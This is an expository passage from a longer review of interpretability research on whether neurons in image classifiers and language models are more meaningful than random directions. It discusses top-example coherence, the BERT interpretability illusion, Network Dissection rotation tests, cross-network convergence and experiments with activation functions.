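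In that case the random direction gets its apparent meaning from the neurons, so its coherent row is not evidence against them. This would be visible in pictures further down the list. At half its maximum activation, the snout neuron is still active only on snouts. The random direction exceeds half its maximum on about 160 pictures, which show the subjects of more than a dozen different neurons.

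How well this explanation works depends on how extreme real activations are. A common measure is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, measured in standard deviations, minus 3. It is zero for a bell curve and large when rare values lie far from the mean. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli* (2016) uses it to compare the responses of neurons in monkeys and in deep networks.

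Mixing many neurons removes most of the excess kurtosis. If n independent neurons have the same variance, the excess kurtosis along a direction v is the sum of vᵢ⁴κᵢ, where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of neuron i. For random directions this averages 3/(n + 2) of the neurons' own excess kurtosis, or 1.2% when n is 256. In the example where every neuron has ten extreme pictures, each neuron has an excess kurtosis of about 550. This leaves about 6 along a random direction, which is enough for extreme pictures to dominate the top of the list. If the neurons had an excess kurtosis of 10, only about 0.1 would remain, and the values along a random direction would be close to a bell curve.

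Real neurons are not independent, so measurements along random directions are more informative than this formula. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such measurements for ESM3, a transformer trained on proteins. The kurtosis of single neurons correlated at 0.97 with that of random directions. For a bell curve, the largest of 100,000 values is about 4.26 standard deviations from the mean, but in the heavy-tailed cases it was 8 or 9. Random directions in a real network can therefore have extreme activations too, though we can't infer from the ESM3 figures how extreme AlexNet's activations are.

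### Some cluster always lies farthest out

The second explanation, which doesn't depend on extreme neurons, is that the late layers of a classifier tend to group pictures of the same class together, because the final layer has to separate the classes. If the activation vectors were dots on a sheet of paper, they would form clumps. A ruler sliding across the sheet in any direction would usually reach the dots of a single clump last. The pictures those dots represent would have something in common, even though the ruler's direction has no meaning.

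The list looks more coherent when the clumps are tighter. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 classes with 50 pictures each. Suppose that along a random direction both the class averages and the pictures within each class follow bell curves. About seven of the top nine pictures come from a single class if the class averages are three times as spread out as the pictures within a class, but only about two do if the spreads are equal. A list can also look coherent when it draws on several related classes, such as ImageNet's dog breeds, which a network is likely to place near one another.

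Rows of white dogs and brown-headed dogs fit this explanation well, but they would also fit the first if AlexNet has neurons for such dogs. The MNIST captions fit this explanation less well, because if each row came from one cluster of digits, we would expect its caption to name a digit, not a stroke that several digits share. Clusters of similar shapes could still have produced those rows.

The two explanations have different consequences for neurons. If extreme activations produced the rows, the random directions look meaningful because the neurons are meaningful. If clusters produced them, the neurons' own rows are suspect too, because a neuron's axis is also a direction and some cluster has to lie farthest along it.

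To test whether a few extreme activations or clustering explains the theme, one could cap every neuron's activation at, say, four standard deviations and find the random direction's top images again. If the new top images no longer share a theme, a few extreme activations were responsible. Otherwise, clustering is the better explanation. Comparing layers would also help, because clusters of whole classes should be much weaker in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures.

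### Directions in BERT whose meaning changes with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues made the same comparison in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), with several of the missing controls, but they used a language model. The model, BERT, is a transformer that Google released in 2018. For each of 624,712 sentences, they took a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's final layer. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

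On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each set of sentences on its own suggested a clear meaning, though the network was the same each time. Across the four sources, the neurons examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

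To see how common such patterns were, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether the set contained top sentences or randomly selected ones.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron's list | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction's list | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
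| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The last row shows that the annotators did not find patterns in everything. The patterns were also about equally strong for neurons and random directions, covering an average of 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences. With so few sets, however, the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points in either direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changing meanings partly to differences between the datasets. The four datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset.

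This explains why the pattern changes, but not why there is a pattern at all. They propose that there is one because neighbouring sentences in the space resemble one another, which is much the same as the cluster explanation. To test this, they compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours. If the top sentences come from one neighbourhood, the two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), and they conclude that the patterns arise mainly from local neighbourhoods. But an overlap of 0.026 is very small, so the test is better evidence that neighbourhoods are one cause than that they are the main one.

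Extreme sentences played a part too. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places across the 768 neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the patterns persisted without the most distant 1% of sentences, and even without the most distant 10%, so a handful of outliers cannot be the whole explanation, at least in BERT. The results also depended on the annotator, as some found patterns in a little over half of the sets they saw and others in about 90%.

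Some directions in BERT do carry information that is consistent across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups and counted the words in each. For about a quarter of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across all five groups within a single dataset, against 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs it did so in all four datasets, where chance would produce almost none. Looking at only the ten sentences that activate a neuron most is a poor way to find such a trend, because the ten may share many other properties.

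The near-tie between neurons and random directions in BERT provides little evidence about image classifiers. BERT's final-layer vectors come from its residual stream, where no element-wise activation function acts, so the argument from activation functions gives no reason to expect neurons to do better than random directions there. The result does make top examples a weaker test, since 82% of random directions passed it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also concludes that a convincing description in this setting does not distinguish a neuron from a random direction.

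*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which studies an image classifier, cites this warning as the reason for sampling images from ten equal intervals between zero and a feature's maximum activation. Even before the BERT study, *Curve Detectors* had examined more than the top images, looking at how one neuron's activations are distributed over the whole dataset and how often it is strongly active. Szegedy and colleagues used only one set of images for each network, so their experiment could not have revealed a change of theme between datasets.

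### What different random baselines control for

Researchers use "random direction" for several different baselines, and a neuron may beat one of them but not another.

| Baseline | How to draw it | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| One isotropic direction | Draw every entry from the same bell curve, then scale the vector to length 1 | Viewers' readiness to see a theme, and any coherence that most directions share |
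| Full random rotation | Draw as many directions as there are neurons, all perpendicular to one another | The same, plus the total information in the set of directions |
| Covariance-matched direction | Draw a vector from a bell-shaped distribution with the activations' covariance, then scale it to length 1 | Activations varying more along some directions than others |
| Random mixture of a few neurons | Pick, say, four neurons, give them random weights and set all other entries to zero | Extreme activations inherited from single neurons |

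An isotropic direction is drawn at random, with every direction equally likely. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) builds one of its baselines from 131,072 such directions. On average, activations vary as much along an isotropic direction as along a neuron axis, because a rotation does not change the total variance. But each isotropic direction mixes all the neurons, so the variance along it tends to be close to that average, while one neuron may vary much more than another. A neuron with unusually large variance or rare extreme activations could therefore stand out for reasons unrelated to meaning.

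Each axis of a random rotation, taken alone, is a uniformly random direction. But 256 directions drawn separately will overlap and cover some parts of the activation space less than others. The axes of a rotation cover the space evenly, which makes it fair to compare how many different concepts they and the neurons detect. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) applies this baseline to AlexNet and finds that rotation significantly reduces interpretability.

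Covariance matching matters when activations spread much farther in some directions than in others. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have variances of 9 and 1. The average variance is 5 along isotropic directions but 7 along covariance-matched ones, because these lean towards the first neuron. The matched baseline is therefore harder to beat for a neuron or learned direction with high variance.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, show that the choice of random directions for comparison can change a conclusion. They moved activation vectors in the language model GPT-2 along different directions and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. Some of the directions came from sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions of which only a few are active on any one input. All the learned directions affected the predictions more than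 isotropic random directions did. Some had a larger effect than the difference between two covariance-matched random vectors, and others had a smaller one, depending on the autoencoder.

They also found a fault in an earlier baseline, which moved each activation vector towards a random one. This partly subtracts the original vector, which accounted for much of the effect. Once they removed the subtraction, differences between two real activation vectors changed the predictions about as much as covariance-matched differences did. These experiments test what the network uses, not what top examples look like, but the choice of baseline raises the same problem in both cases.

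The most direct test of the first explanation for the coherent rows is a mixture of a few neurons. In an equal mixture of four, each neuron has a weight of 0.5, so a neuron that reaches 50 adds 25. The mixture keeps much of the neurons' extreme behaviour but combines up to four subjects. If mixtures look more coherent than isotropic directions, this suggests random directions get their themes from single neurons. If single neurons look more coherent still, extreme activations alone are unlikely to be the reason.

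Random directions may also do worse when the test includes weaker activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe a learned direction from up to 15 of the text passages that activated it most. A second copy of the model used the description to guess which of 100 other passages activated the direction. Half of the 100 did, at varying strengths, so blind guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary sparse autoencoders averaged 0.90, and a version whose directions had to stay close to random starting points averaged 0.88.

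"Close" is a loose description here, because the directions only had to keep a dot product of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Such a direction can still have a dot product of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the model's activation space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a dot product of about 0.02 with that chosen direction. This version could also learn which passages should activate each direction.

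In a stricter version, Korznikov and colleagues fixed at random the weights that determine what activates each direction. Training could still adjust the activation threshold and the decoder, the weights that rebuild the model's activation vector from the active directions. About 30% of the directions in this version scored above 0.7, so some random directions have a describable theme even among examples that activate them less strongly than their top ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) goes further by randomising the network itself, and reports surprisingly similar scores for trained and randomised networks.

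## Rotation experiments: neurons compared with random directions

Viewers find themes in the top images of neurons and random directions alike, so a fair comparison needs a stricter test. Bau and colleagues designed one in 2017. Nobody has to judge whether a row of pictures belongs together. Instead, the test compares the parts of a picture where a neuron is active with labels that people have already given to those parts. Bau and colleagues used it to decide between their two explanations for why neurons seem meaningful:

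1. Recognisable concepts lie along most directions in activation space.
2. Directions that match a concept are unusual, and training settles on a special basis whose axes are the neurons.

They took hypothesis 1 as the default because Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference between neurons and random directions. One can test the two hypotheses by rotating a layer's activations and examining the new axes. If hypothesis 1 is right, the new axes should match about as many concepts as the neurons did, though perhaps different ones, whereas hypothesis 2 predicts fewer matches.

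### How Network Dissection scores a neuron

The test, called Network Dissection, needs pictures with detailed labels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the pixels that show the concept, while labels for scenes and textures apply to a whole picture. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

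Scoring a neuron takes four steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold T that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all these positions.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of its picture, because the map is much coarser (13 × 13 positions in AlexNet's fifth layer). Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T.
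4. For each concept c, measure how well the marked pixels coincide with the pixels labelled c.

The measure in step 4 is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the marked area in picture x, L(x) is the area labelled c, and the vertical bars give the number of pixels in an area. The top of the fraction counts pixels that are both marked and labelled, and the bottom counts pixels that are marked, labelled or both. Both sums run over the pictures that have some label of the same type as c, such as an object label if c is an object. Missing dogs and responding to other things both lower a neuron's score for "dog", so a high score is evidence that the neuron responds to dogs and to little else.

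Suppose the pictures contain a million pixels. The neuron marks 5,000 of them, and 20,000 show dogs. If 3,000 of the marked pixels show dogs, the IoU is 3,000 / 22,000, or about 0.14. If the neuron were unrelated to dogs, about 100 of the marked pixels would show dogs by chance, for an IoU of 0.004.

Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low. In the example, a neuron would need about 960 of its 5,000 marked pixels to show dogs, so a "dog detector" could have four-fifths of its marked area on other things. Its marked pixels would still show dogs almost ten times as often as chance. But for very common concepts, the threshold can be too high. If a concept covered 20% of all pixels, a neuron whose 5,000 marked pixels all showed that concept would have an IoU of only 5,000 / 200,000 = 0.025.

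If a neuron passes the threshold for several concepts, it is labeled with the concept that has the highest IoU. The layer's score is the number of different concepts among these labels, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors. Ten neurons that all detect dogs add only one to this number.

### Rotating the 256 neurons of conv5

Bau and colleagues applied the test to the 256 neurons in conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. They used a version trained on Places205, the collection of scenes that Zhou and colleagues had used. To draw a random rotation Q, they filled a 256 × 256 matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution, then adjusted its columns one after another until all were perpendicular to each other and had length 1. This procedure makes every rotation in SO(256), the set of all rotations of a 256-dimensional space, equally likely. They then scored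 the new axes the same way they had scored the neurons.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, so the neurons matched five times as many different concepts as the same number of random directions. This contradicts hypothesis 1.

The scoring treats neurons and random directions the same way. Every axis gets its own threshold, so an axis that varies more than others gains no advantage. Scoring each axis by its best match among 1,197 concepts inflates the scores of both.

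Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations. A rotation of a 256-dimensional space turns 128 separate planes, each by its own angle. The partial rotation Q^α turns each plane by a fraction α of its angle. The dot product between a new axis and the neuron it started from is typically about 0.94 when α is 0.2, about 0.5 when α is 0.6, and about 0 when α is 1. The number of unique detectors fell as α grew. If neurons were ordinary directions, that number should have stayed the same.

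### Why the rotated network gives the same answers

The lost detectors do not reflect lost information, because the next step can undo the rotation. Write the original network as g(f(x)), where f(x) is the activation vector at conv5 and g stands for all later steps. The altered network applies g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) to the rotated vector r = Qf(x). Qᵀ, which is Q with its rows and columns swapped, reverses the rotation, so

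g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)),

and the two networks give every picture the same probabilities. Bau and colleagues conclude that a layer can be just as useful for classification without having axes that people can interpret.

This network has a built-in step to undo the rotation, and a network without one might struggle. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version of the work, tests this on an AlexNet trained on Places365, a related set of scenes. The researchers froze the layers up to the pooling step after conv5 and retrained the last three layers from new random weights. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with randomly rotated axes, so the later layers learned almost equally well from random mixtures of neurons.

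The outcome is very different when the rotation comes before an activation function. Brown and colleagues tested this in a CIFAR-10 classifier and retrained its later layers, but its error still rose about as much as it did when the rotated layers had random weights instead.

The journal version also repeats the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell significantly in both, and it fell more in the Places365 network, which had more detectors to begin with.

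For five concepts, the researchers compared the best neuron with the best axis of the rotated layer. In most cases the neuron had both the higher IoU and the more consistent top images. The exception was a random direction for heads, whose top images looked highly consistent even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the neuron's. A direction like this would have passed the test Szegedy and colleagues used, which suggests how two groups could reach opposite conclusions about random directions.

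### What human raters made of the same neurons

Automatic labels could be wrong, so Bau and colleagues compared them with human descriptions. They started from phrases that workers had written for Zhou and colleagues, and counted a neuron as interpretable if raters agreed that its phrase was valid. Raters then saw 15 highlighted patches for each interpretable neuron and voted on whether a phrase described most of them, without knowing whether the phrase came from a person or from Network Dissection.

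| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Approval of human phrases | Approval of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, people could interpret 194 of the 256 neurons, or 76%. The automatic labels were less reliable than human phrases in every layer, especially the first, where Broden has few suitable words for what the neurons detect. At conv5, raters approved 86% of the automatic scene labels but only 39% of the texture labels.

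These ratings support the labels at conv5, where the rotation test took place, but the raters saw no random directions, so the ratings do not show that neurons are special. In the BERT study, annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists from random directions, so a rate of 76% for neurons is hard to interpret without a comparison.

### How much the 80% figure can bear

The 80% figure counts distinct labels, not meaningful axes. Suppose 100 neurons are detectors, with 50 distinct labels between them. After a rotation, 60 axes are still detectors, but most respond to sky or buildings, and there are only ten distinct labels between them. The number of distinct labels has fallen by 80%, but the number of labeled axes has fallen by only 40%. The loss of meaningful axes could therefore be smaller than 80% if random directions tend to share a few common concepts.

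The number of detectors also depends on the cut-off, an IoU of 0.04. An axis whose best IoU falls from 0.05 to 0.03 stops counting as a detector, though it has become only somewhat worse at marking the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs left the ranking of the networks unchanged. That is reassuring about the direction of the result, but the size of the drop could still depend on the cut-off.

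Another problem is that Broden's vocabulary is fixed, so a neuron that responds to something Broden has no word for scores badly, however clear its meaning is. This also lowers the scores of random directions, possibly by more. Each Broden label corresponds to a single English word, so a direction for white dogs, like one that Szegedy and colleagues showed, could at best be a mediocre match for "dog" or "white". If random directions mostly represent combinations like these, Network Dissection underestimates them. Even so, hypothesis 1 doesn't explain why concepts with ordinary names lie on neurons so much more often than on random directions.

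The rotation test covered only AlexNet's conv5, in three versions of the network trained on different pictures. The journal version also scores the neurons of four newer designs, including ResNet, and finds more unique detectors in all of them than in AlexNet. It doesn't report rotating them, so the gap between neurons and random directions could be larger or smaller there. Batch normalization, a step in many newer networks that standardises each neuron's activations during training, is one reason for caution. Adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of unique detectors. Its effect can't always be large, though, because ResNet also uses it and had the most unique detectors.

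The test also compares neurons only with random axes, not with rotations chosen to match more concepts than the neurons do. "Special" here therefore means much better than chance, not necessarily the best available. Some mixtures of neurons are meaningful. *Feature Visualization* adds a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and gets a direction for black-and-white mosaics. A random rotation almost never produces such a mixture.

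### How Olah and co-workers judged the conflict

By late 2017, two published results seemed to contradict each other. In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah and co-workers reported that their own experience was broadly consistent with both. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons did.

They gave no rates for either, and they picked the random directions they printed by hand because those directions were interpretable. Their remark is therefore an impression based on looking at a great many neurons, and it adds no measurement to the one by Bau and colleagues. It is still a sensible reading of the evidence. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a random direction can have coherent top images, which is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that such a direction rarely follows a labelled concept across a whole dataset.

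Olah and co-workers did not conclude that neurons are the right units of analysis. They thought that neurons with mixed responses, such as the one for cats, foxes and car bodies, were evidence against that view. They also said they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether any directions were particularly meaningful.

### Axes that recur and axes that match a concept

Network Dissection tests whether an axis matches a concept people have a word for. An axis can also be special because it recurs in separately trained networks. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction, calling the recurrence of an axis "convergence" and its match with an interpretable property "content".

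Convergence and nameable content can occur separately. Two classifiers might share an axis that responds to a blend of texture and lighting that no language has a word for, or each might have neurons that match named concepts, but different concepts in each network. The content results are therefore weak evidence about convergence. In the journal version of Network Dissection, three AlexNets that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of unique detectors, but the same number could come from quite different sets of neurons.

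Testing for convergence has the advantage of requiring no labeling. If each network's axes were an arbitrary result of its starting weights, a neuron in one network should resemble a neuron in another no more than it resembles a random direction in that other network.

### Matching neurons across separately trained networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks on ImageNet with nearly the same design as AlexNet but different random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. To compare two of the networks, they recorded every neuron's activations on the ImageNet validation pictures and computed the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the same layer of the other. Correlation ignores scale, so the results don't depend on whether one network's neurons are more active overall.

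They then paired the neurons in two ways. The first matched each neuron with its most correlated partner, even if that partner was already matched to another neuron. The second gave every neuron a partner of its own, using an algorithm to choose the pairs with the highest total correlation. In the first layer, the correlation with the best partner ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some neurons had an almost exact counterpart in the other network but others did not. On average, the matches were closest in the first layer and weakest in the fourth. The results barely changed with mutual information, a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships.

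The two pairings mostly agreed where matches were good. Where they differed, the one-to-one pairing often gave a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same subject. If one network uses six neurons for faces and the other uses five, the sixth must be paired with a neuron that is almost unrelated to it.

Li and colleagues also tried predicting each neuron's activation from the activations of a few neurons in the other network. The results suggested that the networks may differ by separate changes of basis within small groups of neurons. The researchers conclude that networks share small subspaces but not the axes within them.

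That conclusion weakens the case for neurons less than it might seem to. If six neurons together cover faces, every direction that mixes only those six is also about faces. Two networks can divide up faces differently and still each have six neurons that respond to them. But a random direction in the whole layer mixes faces with everything else.

If the mismatch came from networks having too few neurons, wider networks should match better. Brown and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, in versions up to 32 times the usual width. For each width they trained two networks from different random starts and looked for the reordering of neurons that made the two most alike,

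max over p of Σᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Yₚ₍ᵢ₎),

where Xᵢ is the activation of neuron i in one network, Yₚ₍ᵢ₎ is that of its partner in the other, and p runs over all one-to-one pairings. The match stayed nearly constant as width increased, and remained far from the value of 1 that identical neurons would give.

Earlier studies had suggested otherwise, finding that averaging the weights of two wide networks lost little accuracy if the neurons were reordered first. Brown and colleagues show that this is partly because wide networks tolerate noise. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage when the networks were wider, though the two had nothing in common.

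They also found that two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths, which they take as evidence against convergence. But untrained neurons can match without sharing axes. If all the neurons in a layer become more active on high-contrast pictures, for instance, any neuron in one network will correlate with any neuron in another, and so will many random directions. To test whether the axes match, one has to compare the trained neurons with rotated versions of the same layer.

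In another experiment, Brown and colleagues copied the early layers of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest from a new random start. Copying only two blocks of layers made the later neurons match significantly better, both in ConvNeXt and in vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to pictures. This suggests that part of the mismatch between networks begins in the early layers and passes to the later ones.

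### Convergence measured against rotated axes

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) supplies the missing control by gradually rotating one network's axes while leaving the other's alone, which shows whether the match between them depends on the neuron axes. Its measure can spread a neuron's match over several partners, so it can compare layers of different sizes. The study compares early and late layers of ResNet-20 and VGG-16, another convolutional classifier, across random starts, designs and datasets (CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories). It finds that the axes of different networks align more closely than chance would produce.

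In a larger project, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extended the comparison to brains. They presented the findings at a vision science conference in 2025, in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, and published the full article in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Using only some of the stimuli, they paired each neuron in one system with its most strongly correlated neuron in another. They then measured each pair's correlation on the remaining stimuli, so that a chance resemblance on the first set would not inflate the score. They repeated this after rotating one system by increasing amounts, as Bau and colleagues did. De Varda and colleagues later borrowed the method.

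Suppose, as an idealised case, that every neuron in one network has an exact copy in the other, and that the 256 neurons in each are independent and equally variable. The average correlation between a neuron and its best partner is then 1. After a full random rotation of one network, each neuron's best partner is the axis in which that neuron happens to have the largest weight, and the average correlation drops to about 0.2. Real neurons are correlated with one another, which makes the drop smaller. If the axes were arbitrary, there would be no drop.

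Khosla and colleagues found consistent axes between the brains of different individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and learned tasks, and between brains and artificial networks trained on the same sense, either vision or hearing. The agreement between networks cannot come from a shared set of human labels, because the method uses none. Where the brain data come from scans, each point pools the activity of a great many cells, so a shared axis means a shared preference of a patch of tissue, which is weaker evidence about single neurons.

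Above-chance alignment is compatible with the results of Brown and colleagues. Their networks fell far short of a perfect match, but an imperfect match can still be much better than a random rotation would give. As with the networks that Godfrey and colleagues connected, the shortfall could mean that the same features lie along different directions, or that the networks learned partly different features.

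To tell these apart, researchers can search for the rotation that makes two systems match best. This rotation would raise the score well above that of the neurons if the networks held the same features along different directions, but would help little if they had learned different features. De Varda and colleagues report that the neuron axes of vision networks and of sensory brain areas come much closer to this best score than the axes of language models do. This suggests that the shortfall in vision networks comes more from different features than from rotated axes.

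There is also a mathematical reason to expect some convergence. If the activations of two networks differ only by an invertible linear change, both just before and just after a ReLU, then their neurons must match one to one, apart from order and positive scale. This is because reordering and positive rescaling are the only invertible linear changes before a ReLU that are still linear changes after it.

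*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a stronger result for minimal networks, those with no more neurons than the task requires. Under further conditions, if two such networks agree up to a linear change at the final layer, their individual neurons agree one layer earlier, and so on back through the network. Most image classifiers have more neurons than their task requires, and the wide networks of Brown and colleagues had far more, so the proof doesn't imply that such networks will match exactly.

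## Whether the activation function causes the alignment

Neurons in image classifiers match named concepts better than directions from random rotations of the same layer do. They also better match neurons in other networks. The activation function could explain both results, but so could anything else in the network or its training that acts on neurons individually. We cannot distinguish these causes by rotating a layer of a trained network. Changing the activation function, or examining a layer that has none, gives better evidence.

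### Moving the favoured axes

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird built networks whose activation function favours axes other than the neuron axes. An ordinary tanh layer applies tanh to each neuron's sum. Bird's version measures the vector x along a different set of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on, applies tanh to those values, and adds up the results:

σ(x) = Σ tanh(x · bᵢ) bᵢ.

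Take the earlier pair v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (−0.8, 0.6) as the favoured directions. The vector (3, 4) has the value 5 along v and 0 along w, which tanh turns into about 1 and 0. The output is about (0.6, 0.8), which still points along v. Ordinary tanh would give about (1, 1), which points in a different direction.

If the activation function causes alignment, training should gather the activation vectors around the favoured directions rather than the neuron axes. Bird tested this by rotating a cone from one favoured direction towards another and measuring the share of activation vectors inside it at each angle. In the main experiment, the cone covered everything within about 26 degrees of its centre. If the vectors gather around the favoured directions, this share peaks every 90 degrees.

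Bird tried to remove every other possible cause of alignment. The networks were small autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Classifiers were avoided because having one output per category might favour certain axes. Training used gradient descent with momentum, without normalisation or regularisation such as dropout. In the main network, the activation function came only after the layer under study, so it could not have directly imposed a pattern on the vectors.

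Before training, the count had no such peaks. After training, it peaked at the favoured directions, and in some planes the cone contained around 90% of the pictures. Bird repeated the count in a ten-neuron network, along the neuron axes and along random axes, and found no comparable pattern.

The result is partly a mathematical necessity. The neighbouring weights can absorb a rotation of the activation function, and gradient descent with momentum treats all rotations alike. Bird's network is therefore an ordinary tanh network in rotated coordinates, apart from details of its starting values. If vectors gather around the neuron axes in the ordinary network, they must gather around the rotated axes in Bird's. The result is still informative because it shows that vectors gather around particular axes even when only the activation function favours any.

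Bird also varied the number of favoured directions, which does change the network. With one more favoured direction than neurons, the vectors gathered between the favoured directions in small autoencoders and around them in larger ones. The activation function therefore influences where the vectors gather, but they don't always gather around its favoured directions.

### An activation function without favoured axes

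Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, went on to remove the favoured axes altogether. The new function applies tanh to the length of the vector and leaves its direction unchanged:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x / ‖x‖.

The new function agrees with ordinary tanh on a neuron axis, where both turn (4, 0) into about (1, 0). Off the axes, it turns (3, 4) into about (0.6, 0.8), while ordinary tanh gives about (1, 1). Rotating the new function's input only rotates its output, so the next layer's weights can undo any rotation, as they can in a linear network.

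Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on CIFAR pictures, keeping everything else the same. With ordinary tanh, the activation vectors formed narrow beams along the neuron axes or halfway between them. With the new function, they formed smoother, rounder clouds. Bird also counted how often a vector lay close to a plane through two neuron axes. This number rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with the new function. Deeper networks with the new function formed some clusters, but these generally did not follow the neuron axes. Comparing leaky ReLU with a matching direction-free version gave a similar contrast.

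These experiments are good evidence that an element-wise function can cause alignment. They are weaker evidence about meaning, because they track whole activation vectors rather than individual features. If a picture contains two equally strong features, each on its own neuron, its activation vector lies halfway between those neurons' axes. A beam there could therefore come from one feature spread across both neurons or from two features that each have their own neuron.

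In the earlier study, Bird did find axes that seemed meaningful. One separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, perhaps because of the sky and water in the background. But Bird picked these axes by hand and named them by eye, and some other axes showed no such pattern.

Bird also reports preliminary signs that the clustering is associated with higher reconstruction error. This doesn't contradict the claim that error is lowest when features lie on neuron axes, because that claim compares arrangements under one activation function. A network with a different function might still have lower error than either arrangement gives.

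### Training classifiers towards or away from shared axes

If classifiers can represent features most easily along neuron axes, forcing one to use other axes should make it less accurate. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They added a term to the training objective that either rewarded or penalised alignment between one layer and the corresponding layer of a reference network. They trained 100 AlexNet networks and 80 MyrtleCNN networks, both convolutional designs, for 20 passes through the data each.

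For every layer, the networks that maximised alignment classified pictures more accurately than those that minimised it (p < 0.0001, with 20 networks in each comparison). The gap widened in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the idea that privileged axes help performance when the activation function is non-linear.

Two other explanations are possible. If the reference network was already trained, matching it may have taught the new network useful features, whatever axes they were on. The alignment measure also depends on what the layer represents as a whole, so penalising alignment could have removed useful information as well as rotating it. Repeating the experiment with Bird's direction-free function would help distinguish these explanations, because most of the accuracy gap should disappear if the activation function makes the axes useful.

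### Specialised neurons where no activation function acts

Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, found evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They used brain scans of one person looking at photographs, and predicted the response of each small volume of brain tissue from a network's activations on the same photographs. They then refitted the prediction using only the neurons with the largest weights, and measured how well it predicted held-out data. If a small share of the neurons predicts almost as well as the whole layer, those neurons are specialised in this sense.

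The comparison was with ten random rotations of the layer and with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. A prediction that uses all the axes works equally well with any of these, but how well a prediction from only a few axes works depends on which set they come from. The networks included AlexNet, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two vision transformers.

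Only some networks had specialised neurons, and several of those were transformers, whose layer outputs have no activation function. In some of these transformers, the neuron axes did as well as the principal components. Vision transformers of the same design also had more specialised neurons when trained to match pictures with captions, or trained without labels, than when trained on ImageNet's categories.

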